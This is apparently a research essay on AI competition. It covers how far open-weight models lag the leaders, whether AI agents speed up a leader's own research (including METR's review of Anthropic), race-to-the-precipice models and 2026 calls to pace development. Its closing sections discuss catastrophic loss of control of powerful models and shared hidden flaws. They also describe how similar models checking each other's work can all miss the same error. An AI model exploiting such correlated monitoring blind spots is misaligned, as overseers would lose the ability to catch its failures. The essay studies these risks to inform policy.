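Time horizons should show most directly how quickly rivals catch up, but METR has measured few open-weight models. It added DeepSeek, Qwen, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking to its results in 2025, and its updates from February to May 2026 covered only closed models. In November 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% time horizon of just under an hour, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, added the same day, had one of more than two and a half hours. The leaders had reached one hour in early 2025, so Kimi was about eight months behind. METR runs open-weight models through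 outside providers, whose set-up can affect the results, so part of that gap may not be real.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found a shorter lag of 4.4 months. It estimates that the leading closed models' horizon is 1.74 times as long as that of the best open-weight models and doubles every 5.5 months. That ratio equals 0.8 doublings (log₂ 1.74), so the lag is 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. With METR's more recent doubling time of four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. Mozilla also found that open-weight horizons double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake the closed leaders in about 11 months. But few open-weight models have been measured, so this projection is more likely to reflect an unreliable fit than a coming change of leader.

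Mozilla's 4.4 months and Epoch AI's four months on general benchmarks cover different models and dates, so their closeness is only weak evidence that task length makes little difference. AISI made a cleaner comparison by giving the same models both short and long tasks. The short tasks were 70 separate cyber problems, with five attempts at each. The long task was the 20-hour simulated attack, which has 32 steps and takes place on a company network of about 20 machines. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

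GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short problems and a model nearly seven months older on the long attack. On the attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short problems. On the attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability.

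For GLM-5.2, the lag on short problems was the same at all four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert with ten years' experience. So difficulty alone does not seem to explain the longer lag on the simulated attack. AISI still treats the attack results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model may also stall because it lacks the skill for one step rather than because it loses track of a long plan.

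Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 nearly matches GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work, scoring 88.3 points to Sol's 88.8. Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, a gap that means Fable would win about 63% of comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An agent that loses facts from its own history will have trouble with projects that last for days.

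If a rival lacked only compute, it would resemble an older version of the leader and lag by the same amount at every task length. GLM-5.2 resembles a February model on short problems and a November one on a long attack, which suggests that it lacks something specific to long tasks. Training on long tasks is a likely candidate, because it is expensive and its results are hard to copy from short answers. If task horizons double every four months, the extra lag of nearly three months makes GLM-5.2's horizon about 40% shorter than its results on short tasks would suggest.

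## Whether a leader's own AI widens its lead

If every developer moves at the same speed, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute and the same methods stays five to ten months behind. But AI agents now do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code, setting up experiments and checking training runs, and agents with longer horizons can take over more of it. A leader with better agents than its rival may therefore develop its next model faster, which would widen the gap.

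### The feedback from agents to research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break this feedback into links. More capable models raise a company's research effort, research effort improves its methods, and better methods make the next model more capable. Progress accelerates by itself, without more researchers or chips, if

e × r × c > 1

A 1% rise in capability raises research effort by e%, a 1% rise in research effort eventually improves methods by r%, and a 1% improvement in methods raises capability by c%. If the product e × r × c is below 1, agents still speed up research, but the extra speed fades unless the company keeps adding people or computing power.

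Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because methods and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which makes c about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must then raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped engineers up at all. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold speed-up. That is 9% a point over the 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so on their numbers the loop was not self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

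By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelvefold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Going from fourfold to twelvefold would pass the 15% mark if it took fewer than about seven ECI points. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, and faster coding does not necessarily speed up a company's research by the same factor.

### Six times slower on a tenth of the compute

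Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, show how much a compute shortage could slow a developer down. Two simulated developers start with the same model and methods. One keeps its R&D compute constant, while the other loses 90% of its compute for each of training, experiments and automated research, and stays at that level. The second developer takes about six times as long to go through the same range of capability, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

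The model has two equations:

dX/dt = T × A

growth of A = R / A^φ

X is the effective compute that has gone into the developer's best model, T is the number of training operations the developer can run per year, A is the multiplier for better methods, and R is research effort. As in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the first equation, a better method raises the value only of later training. Their equation instead multiplies all past training compute by the current A, so after a sudden cut it would count improvements in methods toward training runs the developer had finished years earlier.

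X grows at a rate of T × A / X, so a tenfold cut in T immediately makes progress ten times slower. Because methods keep improving while X barely changes, the growth rate then recovers until X grows as fast as A.

Let N be the slowdown that remains. To reach a given X with a tenth of the training compute, moving N times more slowly, a developer needs methods 10/N times as good as the other developer had at that point. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, which makes the next improvement (10/N)^φ times harder to find. Its research effort has also fallen by a factor of 10^λ, where λ measures how much research depends on compute. So N = 10^λ × (10/N)^φ, which gives

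N = 10^((λ + φ)/(1 + φ))

With λ at 0.5 and φ at 1, N is 5.6. If φ is close to zero, the slowdown is 10^λ, or 3.2 times. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast methods are improving today. If they have improved quickly relative to the amount of research done, ideas can't be getting much harder to find, and the slowdown is smaller. The other main parameter is λ, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. The earlier estimate of λ/φ for OpenAI was about 0.95. With that ratio and λ at 0.5, the formula gives a slowdown of 4.7.

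This result is much harsher than the static conversion, partly because the developer with less compute is assumed to learn nothing from anyone else. If it had all the leader's methods, its effective compute would settle at a tenth of the leader's and the two would progress at the same speed. Real followers fall between these two cases. Moonshot, for example, could hardly have come so close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute if it had been working alone at a sixth of the speed.

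The simulations also hold compute constant. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, if both compute budgets keep growing at the same rate, an isolated rival with a tenth of the leader's compute eventually returns to the leader's speed, less than a year behind. The sixfold difference therefore matters mainly if agents speed up research so much that most progress happens before anyone can add many chips.

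### What happens to a three-month lead

Take a leader that is three months ahead and needs another 12 months to reach some milestone, such as agents that can do all of its research. At the leader's pace, the rival has 15 months of progress to make. The table applies the median slowdown from the simulations, with constant compute and no shared methods except in the first row:

| Rival | Months until it reaches the milestone | Gap when the first of them arrives |
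|---|---|---|
| Same speed as the leader | 15 | Leader 3 months ahead |
| Half the leader's R&D compute | 26 | Leader 14 months ahead |
| A tenth of the leader's R&D compute | 90 | Leader 78 months ahead |
| Twice the leader's R&D compute | 9 | Rival 3 months ahead |

In the first row, the feedback can be very strong without changing the lag. The rival's agents reach each level three months after the leader's and then speed up its research just as much. But as progress accelerates, the same three-month lag produces a larger gap in horizon length. The leader's horizon is 1.7 times as long as the rival's if horizons double every four months, and eight times as long if they double every month. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power this way.

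### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this is already happening comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

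Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz points out that a speed-up is hard to see in public models alone, apart from a jump at Mythos Preview, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

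METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would let others check this guess, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can compare the acceleration with public benchmark scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about its cause.

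One alternative explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in a comment thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year apart. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic had earlier credited the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities to human research. METR's guess is about what is sustaining the pace now, so both accounts could be true, but for different months.

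Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises another objection. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. After accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This does not contradict METR's statement about training compute, because experiments use chips separately from training. If Tadepalli is right, a rival that gets equally good agents but cannot afford more experiments will get much less of the speed-up.

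Doubling the overall rate of progress also requires a far larger increase in research labour. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, reasons that if training compute grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be around tenfold. By the same arithmetic, a developer that gets twice as much research labour from its agents as a rival with equal compute improves its methods only 41% faster.

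### What Anthropic said about its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that the overall factor might plausibly have passed 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

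In its share prospectus in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that it already had. Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### Whether experiments hold the agents back

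Faster researchers help less if they have to wait for experimental results. Economists call two inputs complements if each is of little use without the other, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. If AI labour and experiment compute are strong complements, a company with millions of AI researchers will soon run out of chips to test their ideas on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. If a company can substitute compute for staff, it should shift strongly towards compute as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of that shift. They estimated it at 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

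They then tried another version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Frontier models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper, so each such experiment costs more than before. In this version, the estimate of σ was about zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data are not good enough to show which of the two versions is correct. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio far below Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

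The table shows how much faster research effort becomes when labour grows and compute does not, if the two start with equal weight:

| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| About 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The third row corresponds to the case Forethought discusses, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With ten times the labour, roughly what Cotra infers for Anthropic today, the third row is hard to distinguish from the second. So smooth acceleration up to now is little evidence that the acceleration will continue. But if METR is right that AI labour caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, σ cannot be close to zero.

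People who expect a strong feedback reply that better methods also reduce the compute experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that efficiency gains could keep shortening experiments and training runs on the same hardware. If a new method halves the compute a given model needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version this doesn't help, because the developer uses the new method to train a better frontier model, and useful experiments have to scale with it. The two sides disagree about whether small experiments can show what will work in large training runs.

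Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help only at large scale, which suggests that AI software often can't keep improving without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but expects the effect to be small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so most of the gains they measure would still be available if compute stopped growing. Davidson asks the companies to publish data that could test this.

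Ho and Whitfill think the evidence on all sides is shakier than most people realise, as they write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much progress they would make with twice as much of either. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it ruled out.

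### Work that needs judgement

A shortage of good judgement could limit the feedback even if chips don't. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than humans did, according to Newsroom America. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

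Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had done so 50% of the time. But choosing between options in a research project already under way may be easier than inventing a useful test from scratch.

Even a small share of work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up research. If a researcher spends a fifth of their time on decisions that agents can't make, and agents do everything else instantly, the researcher becomes at most five times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, methods then improve 2.2 times as fast. Taken literally, the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report would mean that less than a tenth of their work still depends on them, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings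 on judgement.

Some kinds of progress may also run out sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where a program can check the result, as in making code run faster on a chip. If the code already uses the chip at 50% efficiency, its speed can at most double. If two processes each take half of the compute and agents cut one's use to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half. With such limits, progress would speed up and then slow down, and rivals could catch up during the slowdown. If human judgement remains the scarce input, a leader's advantage also depends partly on people who can leave for another company.

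### Who would pull ahead

A single leader could pull far ahead if AI labour can largely replace experiments and the leader's methods stay secret. It would also have to keep its best agents inside the company, since selling them would speed up other companies' research. Anthropic's redactions are an attempt to keep that kind of advantage. But a near-peer with as much compute would follow a few months later. To stay far ahead, the leader would need to do something decisive in those months, or rivals would have to lack the chips to follow.

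If closely matched developers have similar compute and learn each other's methods, several speed up together. The staggered speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern. The followers then stay only a few months behind, so the leader could use up its lead by voluntarily delaying, even though the gap in what their agents can do keeps growing.

If experiments are the bottleneck, the developer with the most compute can overtake a leader that has better agents. Using the median from the simulations, a rival that starts three months behind with twice the leader's R&D compute would catch up after about four months. The top companies currently differ by less than that. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 is about a quarter larger than Anthropic's current yearly rate, and both figures include the cost of serving customers. If their R&D budgets differed by the same ratio, OpenAI would need about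 16 months to catch up from three months behind. Google, which may own more chips than either, could do it sooner if it used enough of them for research. A leader can buy more chips with the revenue from better models, but data centres are slow to build, so in a fast acceleration most of the advantage would go to whoever already had the compute when it began.

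## How the number and spacing of developers affects racing

Competition becomes a race when being careful slows developers down. A developer that spends a month testing a model, or protecting it from theft, reaches its next model later than a rival that skips the work. Where customers pay extra for safety, competition can instead make developers more careful. How careful developers remain in a race depends on how many take part, how far apart they are and how much they lose by coming second.

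### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

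Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters relative to caution. If µ is 4, the most capable possible team is four points ahead of the least capable, which can make up only one of those points by giving up all precautions. If µ is 0.25, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful team.

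Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting another team win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, so

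s = µ/(e·n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity make everyone less careful, and a larger µ makes everyone more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster under their formulas, first with two teams and then with five:

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
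|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% and 80% | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% and 60% | 56% and 72% | 42% and 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% and 20% | 8% and 33% | 23% and 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% and 0% | 4.7% and 4.0% | 12% and 27% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except in the last row, where each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

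The model also implies that a race is safest when developers don't know where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers can now judge roughly where they stand from public benchmarks and time horizons, at least for released models, so the last column is closest to present conditions.

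### A large lead and a small one

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

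s = Δ/e

If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a large lead of 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. With a small lead of 0.1, it can choose only 0.125, and the risk is 87.5%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. A leader at least 0.8 ahead can take every precaution.

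The number of teams doesn't appear in this formula, so extra teams matter only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two, which averages µ/(n + 1) for n teams. By this reasoning, five developers with one far ahead are safer than two that are evenly matched.

### When a laggard gambles

In this version of the model, the most capable team always wins, so a less capable team never causes the disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops this feature. In its model, two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, with a fixed chance of advancing in each period. At any time, a state can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. Deployment is safe once a state reaches the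 third level.

A simplified calculation shows when the laggard gambles. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, which costs it e, while a disaster costs it 1. Deploying now ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. The gamble then costs d + (1 − p)·e on average, so the laggard prefers it if

p·e > d

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set the risk of deploying the strongest version at 11%. If deploying it would end the race half the time, the laggard gambles whenever enmity is above 0.22. If it would end the race only 15% of the time, the laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.73. In the full model, the laggard also has a reason to wait, because it may catch up.

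A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete using a version it understands better, which has a 1% risk of disaster in the same example. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

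With three states, the safest arrangement can be one leader and two laggards, a three-way tie, or two leaders and one laggard, depending on enmity and on how well the laggards' technology works. So the model gives no general rule for whether an extra competitor near the front adds danger.

It also suggests that safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and neither does if the risk is above about 20%. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore lead both states to deploy it and raise the total risk, although a large enough improvement brings the total risk back down.

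### Which conclusions depend on assumptions

Higher enmity between developers never makes either race safer. The effect of a lead is less certain because it depends on whether a trailing developer can win, or cause a disaster, by deploying an inferior system.

The claim that ignorance is safest also does not always hold. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state may take more risks because it overestimates a rival, or may give up after learning that it is far behind. States that learn they are close, however, cut safety sharply. In that model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead in performance nearly determines who wins.

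The price of compute can matter too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers are identical, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Performance, measured by time horizon, may grow with the 0.454 power of training compute, but nobody has a comparable exponent for safety, so it is unclear which grows faster.

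In all of these models, the developer that finishes first wins a prize and the others miss out on it. But AI companies can earn a great deal in second place, as OpenAI's revenue shows, so commercial rivalry alone might justify a fairly low value for enmity, e. Enmity rises if developers expect automated AI research to make a lead permanent, or if they distrust what the winner would do.

Distrust can increase enmity even when every developer cares about safety. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the example of a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. That developer should not stop alone, and if every developer thinks the same about itself, they will all keep going for the sake of safety.

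### How compute sets the room for caution

The lead in the precipice model, Δ, can be converted into months because one point of capability is what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would take six months, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.5.

The next table does this for a leader whose horizon grows tenfold a year and whose rival has the same methods but less training compute. It assumes six months for full precautions and an enmity of 0.8, both invented. The fourth column shows how much of the lead the leader would lose by stopping all progress for six weeks while its rival continued:

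| Rival's training compute | Elasticity | Lead | Share of lead lost in six weeks | Safety level the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 0.454 | 1.6 months | 85% | 0.34 |
| Half | 0.8 | 2.9 months | 48% | 0.60 |
| A tenth | 0.454 | 5.4 months | 25% | 1 |
| A tenth | 0.8 | 9.6 months | 14% | 1 |

For a given pace of horizon growth, a low elasticity keeps rivals close, so the leader loses its place sooner if it pauses. If near-peers have half the leader's compute, the leader has little room for caution whether the elasticity is low or high.

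A high elasticity gives the leader more time but leaves the laggard with weaker agents. At an elasticity of 0.8, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has less than half the horizon it would have at 0.454. Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that such a rival might give up, or might rush out what it has if it is afraid enough of losing. It might also try to steal the leader's model or sabotage its work, which neither race model includes.

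The American companies are close together and can all earn money from coming second, so one that is slightly behind has less reason to gamble. The American lead over China is wider than the gaps between these companies, and the distrust is greater. If Chinese models are good enough to be worth gambling on, the danger Stafford and colleagues describe is more likely to come from rivalry between the two countries than among American companies.

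### The 2026 calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at its release, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development.

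Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It adds that American companies and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China if they slow down alone. The precipice model gives a little more reason for hope, because in it a developer with a long enough lead will be careful without any agreement. But the American companies don't have leads that long over each other.

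Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the employees' phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments help companies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Coordination would let American developers gain time without giving up their commercial position or the country's lead. Evaluators matter because a developer can see a rival's released model but not how carefully the rival trained it. Without verification, a developer that keeps to a limit can't tell whether the others do.

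In November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The delay probably shortens Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Two or three days is about 3% of a three-month lead.

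Anthropic's other measure has a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this wait as AI research accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to five months, assuming the wait applies to every model improvement.

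These choices are roughly what the precipice model predicts for a close race. If the elasticity is 0.454, a developer that alone accepted a two-month delay would lose more than its entire lead over a rival with half its compute. Anthropic adopted the short wait by itself and asked for a law to impose the long one on everyone. One company's decisions are weak evidence for a model, though, and there are other possible explanations. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

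The cost of a delay also depends on what a developer delays. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as saying that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, releasing a finished model six weeks late loses about a third of it, unless rivals are late too. Developers with close competitors have the least time to earn the money back, so they have the most to lose from holding back a finished model.

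### Can competition reward care?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also produce a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Amodei reports that other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have named it.

If care brings in good researchers or customers, it slows a team less. Suppose a team's score is c − k·s, where k is below 1. The leader can then maintain a safety level of Δ/(k·e), so halving k doubles the safety that a given lead supports, up to the maximum. The effect is probably stronger for practices that outsiders can see and admire than for slow internal checks.

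Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this does more harm than good, because Anthropic draws others into racing on capability as well as safety, and its own safety standard is too low. A developer can set an example from second place, which Mowshowitz would prefer.

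Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is mainly about time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

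*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. It finds that when the rewards for coming first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A six- to twelve-month gap might fall within that range, but nobody has measured the range for AI.

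### Does slowing down protect the largest companies?

Critics object that a slowdown would protect the companies asking for it. In September, NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported the argument that slowing the largest developers could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that block new competitors.

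Whether the critics are right depends on the rule. A freeze that stopped every developer where it now stands would preserve the present order, so followers would have good reason to oppose it. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would narrow the gap. If it slowed the leader by two months while a follower four months behind continued at full speed, the follower's lag would shrink to two months.

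Compulsory testing and audits add to the fixed cost of staying at the frontier. The added cost is minor for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, but it could keep out a newcomer with a hundredth of their budget. Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting models well below the frontier. It is harder to keep a government power to block releases from favoring large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and withstand delays.

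Agreements on pace among the leading companies deserve the most suspicion, because competitors that jointly limit their output often do so to raise prices. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties.

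A binding limit on every developer's pace could curb the spending contest that Sutton described. If the limit reduced the yearly cost of staying at the frontier by more than it reduced the available profits, the market could support more frontier developers. But if it left that spending unchanged and only kept newcomers out, the critics would be right.

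## Safety with one leading developer and with several

Suppose each frontier developer has a 2% chance a year of a catastrophic failure, such as losing control of a powerful model. The figure is invented, but it shows how the number of developers affects the total risk. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers has one in a given year is

1 − 0.98^n

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of a failure each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 2% with one developer, 6% with three and 18% with ten. Over ten years, it is 18% with one developer and 87% with ten. The gap would be wider if competition led each of the ten to take fewer safety precautions.

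The formula assumes that each developer adds a separate risk. If the risk instead depends on the total number of powerful agents running, one company could be about as dangerous as ten companies that run the same number between them.

### Shared flaws and mutual defence

Developers' failures are probably not independent either. Companies train on much of the same text, use many of the same methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so the same hidden flaw may appear in all their models. Suppose each developer's 2% chance of failure includes a 1.5% chance that a shared flaw makes all of them fail together. The chance that at least one of ten developers fails then falls from 18% to about 6%, but the chance that all ten fail rises from almost zero to 1.5%.

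Shared flaws are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when similar systems check the same work and all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. If each checker misses 10% of errors, three independent checkers will all miss the same error one time in a thousand, while three copies of one model could all miss it one time in ten. This risk would be especially high if most of the world's checking relied on a single developer's model.

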